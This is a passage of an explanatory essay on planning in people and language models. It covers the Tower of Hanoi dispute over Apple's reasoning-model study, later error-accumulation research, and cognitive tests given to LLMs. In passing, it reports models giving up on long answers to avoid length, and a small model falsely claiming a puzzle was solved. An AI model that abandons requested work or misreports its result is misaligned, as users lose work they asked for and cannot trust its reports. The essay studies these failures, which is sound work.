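Whether a TOL-F score measures planning is a separate question. Debelak, Egle and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Planning Ability*, examined whether the test measures a single trait. The relative difficulty of its problems was the same for men and women but differed between people below and above 42. Comparing patients with people their own age partly accounts for this age difference. But a younger and an older person with the same total score may have found different problems hard, perhaps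 for different reasons.

Even if TOL-F reliably measures a single trait, that trait could be memory, inhibition or general reasoning rather than planning. Its problems are also well structured. People can see the goal, have only a few legal moves and can easily tell when they have finished, so the test doesn't measure most of what went wrong for the architect or for the patients who planned the couple's finances.

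## What happened when language models were given the Tower of Hanoi?

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published a test of reasoning models that used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models solved none of the puzzles above a certain size. Much of the dispute that followed was about how the researchers had scored the answers and what a failure meant, questions familiar to neuropsychologists.

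### Apple's experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, had two complaints about the mathematics benchmarks that developers normally use. A model may have seen the answers during training, and a tester can't make the questions harder in small, controlled steps. With a puzzle, the tester can simply add a disk, and a program can check every move. They chose four puzzles:

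- Tower of Hanoi: move a whole tower from the first peg to the third.
- Checker Jumping: swap the red and blue checkers in a row by sliding or jumping them, without moving any backwards.
- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

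The team mainly compared reasoning models with similar standard models. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the standard model DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, whose reasoning they couldn't read. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words, parts of words or brackets) per answer. The team collected 25 answers from each model for each puzzle size.

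The models had no tools and had to reply with a complete list of moves, which a simulator then carried out. An answer was correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if the solution was longer than necessary. Tower tests for people, by contrast, usually penalise extra moves and often block illegal ones.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model.

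Claude with reasoning was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which take 31 moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that it solved under 80 per cent of the puzzles with seven disks and almost none with eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 per cent with eight disks and failed with nine.

The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which they began to fail. Their reasoning then got shorter, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models use extra reasoning.

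### Did the models run out of space?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) replied within days, arguing that the models failed at Hanoi because the answers didn't fit within the token limit. Its first author is Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus, and its second, Alex Lawsen, worked at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

The first version of the comment "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", dated 10 June, assumed that a model had to write out the whole sequence of moves again at every step. The number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves, which put the limit at seven or eight disks, about where the models had failed. But Apple's prompt asked for only one complete list of moves in the answer. By the comment's formula, eight disks would take about 325,000 tokens, yet DeepSeek-R1 solved some eight-disk puzzles with a limit of 64,000.

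Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), all Pfizer employees, made a better estimate in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, counting about eight tokens per move. At that rate, a full solution takes about 2,000 tokens for eight disks and 33,000 for twelve, and no longer fits at thirteen. In the revised version of the earlier comment, Lawsen also put the limit at twelve to thirteen disks and conceded that the models fail well before it.

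The limit did make the largest puzzles meaningless. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) reports that Apple's original test went up to 20 disks, which take more than a million moves. Shojaee and colleagues dropped every size above 12 in their revised paper. Even 12 disks leave little room, because the prompt also asked the models to write complete lists of moves while reasoning. A model that wrote the list in both its reasoning and its answer would need about 65,500 tokens.

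In the revised Apple paper, the models' first wrong move with eight disks typically came at about move 40 of 255, though another passage in the same version puts it at about move 50. With ten disks, it came at about move 100 of 1,023. A model that runs out of space leaves a correct list unfinished, but these models made a mistake early on. Apple's argument is therefore stronger for puzzles of seven to ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues later published their paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

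### Models that stop early

An early mistake doesn't show that a model was trying its best. Opus and Lawsen argued that the grader couldn't distinguish a model that was unable to solve the puzzle from one that chose not to write out the full solution. They quoted a model's reply that someone who had repeated the test posted online. The model had stopped "to avoid making this too long".

One reply shows that this happens, but not how often. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the frequency. They gave six models whole-tower puzzles without tools and had other language models search the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up in 73 per cent of its failures and DeepSeek-R1 in 66 per cent. Apple had tested both models, so many of the failures it reported may also have been cases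 of giving up.

These percentages are rough. When three people labelled 50 samples of reasoning, the automatic method wrongly flagged 21 per cent of those without such a statement and missed 20 per cent of those with one. A model may also mention the length of a puzzle it couldn't have solved anyway.

Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful reasoning that contained no complaints about length. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of such complaints fell from 63 to 34 per cent, but the model solved only two of 30 puzzles, up from one. For this model at least, giving up was probably not the main obstacle.

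Giving up might also explain why the reasoning became shorter near the point of collapse. Khan and colleagues compare the models to a person who sees that planning thousands of moves in their head is hopeless and doesn't try. This explanation is plausible, but Igbinedion and colleagues found that wrong answers containing complaints about length were longer than other wrong answers. That finding doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because the complaints may be more common on bigger puzzles.

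Opus and Lawsen were therefore partly right about the grader. A model that stops early has failed to do what the tester asked, like a child who loses patience with a tower test, but we can learn little from that failure about whether it could have found the moves. The Apple team filtered out answers that ignored the requested format, so a flat refusal may not have counted as a failure, but a shortened list would have.

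### Small errors over many moves

Khan and colleagues also pointed out that even a very reliable model will usually fail if the list of moves is long enough. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets *m* moves right with probability *p*ᵐ. A model that gets 99.99 per cent of moves right would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks in 44 per cent of attempts. They thought Apple should have compared its results with this baseline.

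In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues answered the related criticism that a language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so a long answer gives it more chances to pick a bad one. When they switched this randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, the model failed at eight disks instead of nine. They concluded that random choice wasn't the main cause of the failures.

This test doesn't rule out small errors that add up, because a model can make occasional mistakes even when it always picks the most likely token. The twenty-five answers also amount to little more than one attempt, since a model without randomness gives nearly the same answer every time and there is only one whole-tower puzzle of each size.

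Apple's main results are better evidence against a constant error rate. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so a model with a constant error rate per move that solves 80 per cent of seven-disk puzzles should solve about 64 per cent of eight-disk ones (0.8 squared). Claude solved almost none of the eight-disk puzzles, so either its errors became more frequent or it changed its approach, for example by no longer working through the moves.

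However, Igbinedion and colleagues found a much more gradual decline when they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 74 per cent of seven-disk puzzles and 41 per cent of eight-disk ones. With a constant error rate per move, it would have solved about 55 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles. Their prompt was different, and the models had to write each move as a short sentence instead of three numbers in brackets. The sudden collapse may therefore depend partly on how Apple presented the puzzle, just as small changes to a tower test can affect people's scores.

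In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), language models had to give only the first moves of a ten-disk solution. The researchers labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised list of moves wouldn't work. Accuracy fell as they asked for more moves, and the curve matched what would be expected if small random errors accumulated. The match doesn't rule out other causes, but it shows that a steep fall in accuracy needn't mean that a model has lost the method.

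### River Crossing and the measure of difficulty

The critics were right about some of the River Crossing puzzles. Apple used a three-person boat for all the larger groups, but six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that small, so the models scored zero on puzzles that had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from their revised version and explained that six pairs need a boat for four.

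The correction doesn't change the main result, because the models already failed with three pairs. That puzzle takes only 11 moves, and Claude's moves were typically valid only up to about move 4.

The models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but failed River Crossing puzzles that needed about ten. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer River Crossing solutions in training. Opus and Lawsen point instead to the number of choices at each step. A solver who knows the Hanoi pattern never has to choose between moves, but in River Crossing the solver has to search among many possible boatloads.

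Both explanations could be true, and either would make the number of moves a poor measure of difficulty, as it is for the Tower of London. Every Hanoi puzzle in Apple's test required moving a whole tower, so adding disks mainly tests how long a model can continue without making a mistake.

### Writing a program instead

Opus and Lawsen asked several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had tested, to write a program that solves a 15-disk tower instead of listing the 32,767 moves. They reported very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but admitted that they had run too few trials for a proper statistical test. The result is still easy to believe, because the program is only a few lines long and appears in many programming courses.

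Shojaee and colleagues replied that writing the program proves little, because a model has probably seen it in training and can repeat it without understanding the puzzle. They compared this to a student who wants to use software to solve the integrals in a mathematics exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands.

The program shows that the model has a correct general method available, so it is hard to argue that it failed at eight disks because it lacked one. Giving the models the algorithm in Apple's own test also didn't help them. The program doesn't show that the model worked out the method itself, but a correct list of moves wouldn't show that either.

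Other researchers gave the models tools. Song and colleagues used Apple's four puzzles and tried three kinds of help:

- The model wrote a program in the language Python, and the computer ran it.
- The model wrote a program and then worked through it itself, without running it.
- The model wrote part of the answer, noted the current position on a scratchpad, and continued from that note in the next round.

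With the scratchpad, for example, a model could write the 1,023 moves for ten disks in batches of 300, 300 and 423. Song and colleagues found that, with suitable tools, reasoning models did better than standard models at every level of difficulty, and highlighted large improvements on River Crossing and Blocks World. There were still some puzzles that neither kind of model solved.

These results undermine one of Apple's findings, that long reasoning brings no advantage on the hardest puzzles. They are less informative about planning on Hanoi. Song and colleagues themselves call the puzzle a beginner's programming exercise, and running a familiar program solves it without any planning during the test. Using the scratchpad is closer to moving real disks, because the solver doesn't have to reconstruct the position from a long list of moves.

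Khan and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, the reasoning model o4-mini and the standard model GPT-4o, a Python tool for River Crossing. Both then solved puzzles with up to five pairs. Without the tool, o4-mini had labelled some solvable puzzles "logically impossible". On a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, GPT-4o used a faulty method and didn't detect that the solution was invalid. o4-mini also started with a faulty method, but it tested the solution, found the mistake and switched to a method that worked.

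Both models could write and run a program, but on this puzzle only o4-mini used the result to correct its plan. Tools can therefore expose a difference between models, but this handful of recorded conversations is too small to show how often either model would succeed.

### Do the results reveal a general limit?

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, cope well with cases like those in their training data and badly with others. On this view, a model that solves four disks may seem to have learned a general method, but its failure on eight shows that it hasn't. He concluded that nobody can rely on such a model to solve a complex problem.

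Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, which weakens the argument. He replied that people often fail for lack of memory, whereas a computer has plenty, and that general AI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. The point about memory is not very convincing, because a model can refer back to the moves it has written but still has to work out from them where every disk is, however much storage it has.

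Other researchers objected that Apple's puzzles can't support such a general claim. Someone who had to write out 1,023 moves by hand would probably make a mistake or write a program instead, but that wouldn't show that they can't reason. The critics also argued that reasoning ability comes in degrees, and that a few puzzles that testers can enlarge until every model fails don't establish a fundamental limit. They wanted instead a mathematical proof or a consistent trend across many tasks, along with a reason to expect that further progress won't remove the limit.

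This is a strong objection to the claim that language models can't reason, but a weaker one to Marcus's point about reliability. A person who uses a program to work out the moves still gets the right answer, and so does a model that can run code. But some long tasks have no ready-made program, and a model that makes a mistake every hundred steps will have trouble with them unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

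### How newer models do

The study by Igbinedion and colleagues is also the most detailed recent test without tools. It included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking, both released after the Apple paper. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

| Model | 5 disks | 7 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98 | 74 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
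| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 82 | 55 | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 60 | 29 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 52 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 96 | 66 | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 99 | 83 | 61 | 22 | 4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also gave up much less often, with complaints about length in only 11 per cent of its failures. Its solutions were still not perfect, which again suggests that giving up was only part of the problem.

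The figures are approximate, because some are impossible with the 30 puzzles per size that the researchers describe. Two per cent of 30, for instance, is less than one puzzle. The column for 12 disks is also unfair to the Claude models. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that Claude needs about 25 tokens per move in their format, or about 102,000 tokens for 12 disks. Its limit was 64,000, so the test repeated one of the mistakes in Apple's first version.

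Other models may have got further. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided complete failure on Hanoi at the fourth of several difficulty levels. But *The Deterministic Horizon*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that leading models become less accurate on tasks that require an exact sequence of more than roughly 19 to 31 steps. Most models in the table went well beyond that on Hanoi, since seven disks take 127 moves. The threshold evidently depends on the task, and a familiar repeating pattern probably helps.

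Since at least mid-2025, the number of disks has not been a serious obstacle for models that can run code. The evidence on models without tools is out of date. All the models in these tests are about a year old or older, and there seems to be no published test of the strongest models of late 2026 under Apple's conditions. The collapse Apple found at eight disks therefore applies to models from early 2025 and does not establish a limit on current ones.

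## Did the models fail to find a plan or to carry it out?

One way to tell is to give the model a plan. If it then succeeds, finding the plan was probably the obstacle. Apple's team tried this on two of their puzzles, and the models did no better.

### When the method is in the prompt

Shojaee and colleagues repeated their Tower of Hanoi test with a solution method, goal recursion, written out in the prompt like a short program. Accuracy still fell to zero at about the same number of disks. The researchers had expected an improvement because working out a method should take more computation than following one.

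This suggests that finding a method wasn't the obstacle, as does the models' success at writing a program for the puzzle. In a published record of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving a two-disk puzzle, the model wrote out the same recursive method without being given it.

It is less clear that the models made mistakes while trying to follow the algorithm. The prompt only gave the model the option of using it "as a scratchpad", and comparing accuracy can't show whether it did. A model may not have used the algorithm, or may have stopped short of writing the full list because of its length. Goal recursion is also hard to follow, because the solver has to remember many unfinished goals. Owen's patients had a much easier task in the yoked control, where they copied one move at a time.

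Critics objected that giving a model a famous algorithm can't help if the model already knows it. Shojaee and colleagues replied with the same experiment on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a search procedure that tries each possible move, continues from there, and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to find the solution by trial and error, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether models can carry out a plan they already have.

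### Can small errors look like a collapse?

As Khan and colleagues pointed out, a model that gets each move right with probability *p* completes a run of *L* moves with probability *p*ᴸ, if its errors are independent. If it makes one mistake per thousand moves on average, *p* is 0.999:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
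| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This model is as likely to get the last move right as the first. Its success rate falls quickly because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A graph of success rate against number of disks can therefore make a steady error rate per move look like a sudden loss of ability.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a run can be before the chance of success drops to *s*:

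*L* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If each move independently has probability *p* of being correct, a model has an even chance of making 69 moves without a mistake when *p* is 0.99, 693 when it is 0.999 and 6,931 when it is 0.9999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a run about ten times as long, but on the Tower of Hanoi that adds only three or four disks.

A steady error rate also implies that the first mistake should come no earlier in a large puzzle than in a small one. If *p* is the chance of getting each move right, the chance that the first mistake comes at move *k* is *p*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*), which doesn't depend on the number of disks. But Shojaee and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with ten.

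I don't put much weight on that comparison. If the error rate is constant, the position of the first mistake varies widely between attempts. When the average is move 100, about 40 per cent of attempts will go wrong within the first 50 moves. Even if both of Apple's figures are averages over 25 attempts, a gap of 50 moves is slightly less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. Twelve disks is also the size at which a full answer barely fits within the token limit, so the model may have been taking shortcuts.

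Apple's results for seven and ten disks are stronger evidence against a steady error rate. Claude solved just under 80 per cent of the seven-disk puzzles, which corresponds to about one mistake in 570 moves. At that rate, half of its ten-disk attempts should have got past move 390, but the first mistake typically came at about move 100. Claude seems to have made mistakes several times as often on the larger puzzle.

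Errors may also depend on one another. *A model of errors in transformers* reports that the *p*ᴸ formula fitted its data poorly. The explanation it proposes is that a language model gives slightly wrong weights to the earlier text when it produces each token. These small errors tend to push in the same direction, so they add up as the text gets longer. The output stays correct until the total passes a threshold. In a simple version of the resulting formula, the chance of a perfect answer is 1 − e^(−1/(*rL*²)), where *r* measures the noise. If this curve and the steady-error curve both pass through 50 per cent at 100 moves, they differ on either side:

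| Moves | Steady error rate | Errors that add up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

The second curve stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, which is closer to the collapse Apple described. The good fit is weaker evidence about the cause, because the full formula has two adjustable numbers and a version that assumes uncorrelated errors fitted about as well. Whatever the cause, accuracy on the Hanoi task collapsed even though the prompt included the binary rule for which disk to move.

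### A task with no planning in it

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires only execution. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 to 7. The sequence of words is the plan, and the list supplies all the knowledge the model needs.

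In the first test, seven models of different sizes had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest two almost always got the first step right, but even the best model kept a correct total up to the fifteenth turn in fewer than half of its runs. At a steady accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, the share of correct runs would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

The models also became less accurate on individual turns as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text reduced accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a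 model becomes more likely to make a mistake when the conversation contains its earlier mistakes. Very large models lost almost no accuracy with a long correct history, but still became less accurate when the history contained mistakes.

Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family were not affected by it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

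Self-conditioning is therefore unlikely to explain much of Apple's result. Apple's main models were reasoning models, and an answer failed at its first wrong move, so the list of moves contained no earlier mistakes to influence the model, although the reasoning before the list might have. The growing length of the text more likely caused the first wrong move.

The researchers then gave each model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large standard models that had to answer immediately reached no more than about six. These figures can't be converted into numbers of Hanoi moves, because numbers can be added in any order or in groups, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the position after the previous one.

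Sinha and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested must have had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before failing. That is reasonable for a whole-tower puzzle, where one rule generates every move. But in general, a good start shows only that the solver had planned the first moves. The people in Phillips's experiment could see about two subgoals ahead, so they too would have begun well on a problem they hadn't fully worked out.

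### A few moves at a time

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long answers cause the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached. They tried three to ten disks, with ten attempts at each size, and the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. They concluded that the limit on output length couldn't be the whole explanation and that the model had trouble with the complexity of the puzzle itself.

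The first conclusion is sound, since no single answer came near the limit. The second doesn't follow, because an eight-disk solution still takes 255 correct moves, and small errors can accumulate across many short answers just as they do in one long one.

Asking for a few moves at a time also makes the task require more planning. A model that writes the whole list can continue a pattern, but one that starts in the middle of a solution has to work out what the position requires. People find irregular positions like these harder than a whole tower. The researchers also hadn't supplied a method, so the models could fail by choosing a bad continuation or by carrying out a good one badly.

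They also had two copies of the model solve the puzzle by taking turns to propose the next few moves. The pair did much worse and began to struggle with only four disks. In most attempts, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without getting closer to the goal. A solver who has lost track of the disks will usually soon make an illegal move, so these loops look more like a failure to plan. Perhaps each copy had a workable idea and kept undoing the other's work.

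### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked a model for one move at a time. Their system, MAKER, solved a 20-disk tower in the minimum 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small standard model, without code execution.

Each prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a method. The method was the move pattern for an even number of disks, which requires no look-ahead. The million-move run therefore tested only execution. Meyerson and colleagues say they chose this design to separate execution from insight.

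Execution still had to be extraordinarily reliable. At one mistake per thousand moves, a run of this length would contain about a thousand mistakes. MAKER dealt with this by asking for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³)

When *p* is 0.999, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the whole run succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. The success rate falls to 34 per cent when *p* is 0.99, so voting makes the whole run reliable only if the individual answers are already very accurate.

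The system also threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but they weren't entirely. One move took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers, the model had read a stack of eleven disks upside down, mistaking disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and so it put disk 13 on that peg. If most answers had contained the same mistake, voting would have selected the wrong move.

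The error rate per move hardly changed as the researchers added disks, so choosing a single move is evidently not much harder with a taller tower. This supports the idea that the models in Apple's study made more mistakes on larger puzzles because they had to give every move in one long answer, though the two experiments used different models and methods.

MAKER's success is not evidence that the model can plan, because the researchers had decided what counted as a step and how to choose it, and an ordinary program passed the position from one call to the next and counted the votes. Still, when the researchers didn't supply a method, language models suggested this one more often than any other, so the models could probably have found the plan themselves.

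### Wrong moves and wrong positions

A solver without a physical puzzle has to choose each move and also work out the position it produces. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) scored these two steps separately. They gave models a method for the Tower of Hanoi and one for Checker Jumping, and asked for the next move and the resulting position.

Most of o4-mini's mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi were wrong moves. When it failed on Checker Jumping, it had usually chosen the right move but written down the wrong position. It typically left one red checker out of a long row, making the board one place too short. Language models are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, but a Hanoi position is easier to copy because every disk has its own number.

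The prompt contained the move pattern for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that made a wrong move had misapplied the pattern and had not necessarily failed to plan. Choosing the wrong move and losing track of the position were therefore both failures of execution, but they matter differently for an AI agent. An agent with a working copy of the puzzle can read the new position from it, so it wouldn't need to remember details such as the number of red checkers, but it would still have to choose the move.

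*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-disk attempt that shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model failed to find a plan or to carry it out. Qwen3-4B, a small model running without long reasoning, made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. More invalid moves followed, and its output ended with a claim that the puzzle was solved. The researchers classify this as a failure to keep track of the position.

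The move itself gives some support to that reading. In the shortest solution, move 23 is a move of the smallest disk, which can legally go to either of the other pegs. If the model was following that solution, an illegal move means that it had the smallest disk on the wrong peg or tried to move a different disk. Having the smallest disk on the wrong peg would be a mistake about the position, but trying to move a different disk could also be a mistake about which disk to move next. This is only one attempt by a weak model. Whatever caused the first mistake, the model failed to notice it, although checking each move against the rules would have been enough to catch it.

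### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting worked for MAKER because mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi were fairly rare and spread out. Pushkin and Abbé found the same for o4-mini, which got any single move wrong in at most 8 per cent of attempts with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, by contrast, most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time. For those moves, taking more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

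An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are concentrated on a few moves. Checker Jumping with 12 checkers of each colour takes 168 moves. Suppose a model always gets 167 of them right but gets the other right only 10 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy would be 99.5 per cent, and the *p*ᴸ formula would predict success in 41 per cent of attempts. The model would succeed in only 10 per cent, and with voting it would hardly ever succeed.

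The hard moves also differed from one model to another. In the Checker Jumping failures that Pushkin and Abbé inspected, they often came at positions that a particular model copied badly. The puzzle itself doesn't seem to become harder at these moves, as it does for people at a conflict move.

Their system, LEAD, tries to recover at these points. It first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they differ, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves and positions, starting both from the current position and from the one before, and then takes a vote on the move in question. GPT-5.2 got one difficult step right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

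| Method, o4-mini on Checker Jumping | 11 of each colour (143 moves) | 12 of each colour (168 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| One move at a time | 14% | 0% |
| One move at a time, with voting | 76% | 16% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% |

LEAD needed about four times as many tokens as voting. Looking ahead by writing out future positions gave the model another chance to get the current step right. The model wasn't using look-ahead to find a plan, because it already had one. Splitting a task into isolated steps protects a model from long, confusing text, but it also removes the surrounding moves that could expose a mistake.

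These results also cast doubt on Apple's interpretation of its Checker Jumping experiment. Apple's models were already failing with four checkers of each colour, and including a search procedure in the prompt didn't help. Given a rule that directly identifies a good move, o4-mini could sometimes solve a puzzle six times as long, even without voting. The models and prompts were different, and o4-mini only had to produce one move at a time, but finding the moves may well have been part of the difficulty for Apple's models on this puzzle.

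### When the plan is the hard part

River Crossing gives the clearest sign of a planning problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles, again with ten attempts each. It reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, although those puzzles need far fewer crossings.

With four seats, an easy routine is for one pair to stay in the boat and take the others over one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. This doesn't work with five pairs and three seats, because the boat can't hold two pairs. Very few sequences of crossings are safe, and the solver has to search for one.

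The model did better with 100 pairs than with five, even though 100 pairs require a longer sequence of crossings, so it probably failed on the smaller puzzle because it couldn't find a plan. A tester could check this by giving the model a correct list of crossings for five pairs and asking who is on each bank after every trip. If the model can answer correctly, it isn't failing the puzzle because it loses track of the passengers.

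## Can tests of human executive function be given to language models?

When a patient fails a planning test, a neuropsychologist usually also tests memory, attention and rule-switching, because a weakness in any of them could explain the failure. Researchers began giving such tests to ChatGPT within two months of its release in November 2022. Most of the tests are easy to turn into text, but a language model's score is much harder to interpret.

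### An early failure on the Tower of London

In *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools*, Loconte, Orrù and colleagues (2024) gave Italian tests of frontal lobe function to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and later to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. GPT-4 scored in the normal human range on everything except planning.

The planning test was a text version of the Tower of London. The researchers described the beads and the goal, gave one worked example and allowed three attempts at each of twelve problems. A model earned three points for solving a problem on the first attempt, two on the second and one on the third, so the maximum was 36. GPT-4 scored 8, GPT-3.5 scored 7, Claude 2 scored 2 and Llama 2 scored 0. Fewer than one in a hundred healthy people score as low as GPT-3.5 did.

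Loconte and colleagues rated all four models as severely impaired in planning. However, the models failed mainly by making illegal moves, which ended the attempt, and GPT-3.5 often misdescribed the position it had reached. Owen's computer ignored illegal moves, so his patients could carry on. The models may also have planned badly, but a test that stops at the first illegal move can't show whether they did. GPT-4 correctly answered five questions about where some balls were, but it didn't have to update the position after a move. All four models date from 2022 or 2023, so their scores aren't evidence about current models.

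### Large memory, weak control?

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave memory tests, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the flanker task to six open models from 2024. In the flanker task, the test-taker responds to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB and ignores the others. The researchers used 30 versions of each prompt so the results wouldn't depend on one wording. The human figures come from earlier studies.

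| Task | Six models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits in order | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Say whether a symbol matches the one two back | 68–89% | 91% |
| Sort cards by a hidden, changing rule | 12–32% | 77% |
| Flanker task with conflicting letters | 40–60% | 93–96% |

De Langis and colleagues concluded that these models have plenty of memory but lack the control to use it well. The flanker result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. There are two possible answers, so guessing would get 50 per cent of the conflicting strings right, whereas a model that always followed the distracting letters would get them all wrong. The models may have had trouble finding the middle letter. They did well when all the letters called for the same answer, but they didn't need to find the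 middle letter to answer those strings.

The card-sorting errors are even harder to interpret. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave the same six models a very similar test, also with 102 cards and 30 prompts. In that study, 31 to 50 per cent of all answers followed the previous rule. In the 2026 study, no more than 10 per cent did, and most errors followed no recognisable rule. A clinician would see the repetition typical of frontal lobe damage in the 2025 results, but a failure to work out any rule in the 2026 results.

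Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), by contrast, found no weakness in card sorting when the models could reason in writing. In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, they tested three leading models of 2024 and 30 people. The table shows how many times, on average, each model sorted ten cards in a row correctly under one rule when given the cards as text. The people averaged 4.7.

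| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning in writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Reasoning helped the smaller models less consistently. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got 47 per cent of the conflicting flanker strings right. A version trained to reason got 91 per cent right but was no better at sorting cards.

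The largest of these comparisons, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gave 13 tasks to 54 open models. Its results also suggest that weak control is partly due to model size. On a text version of the Stroop test, the models' accuracy fell from 93 to 56 per cent when the word conflicted with the colour, while people's fell from 98 to 93 per cent. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra interference was small enough to be due to chance.

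### A test-taker that can reread everything

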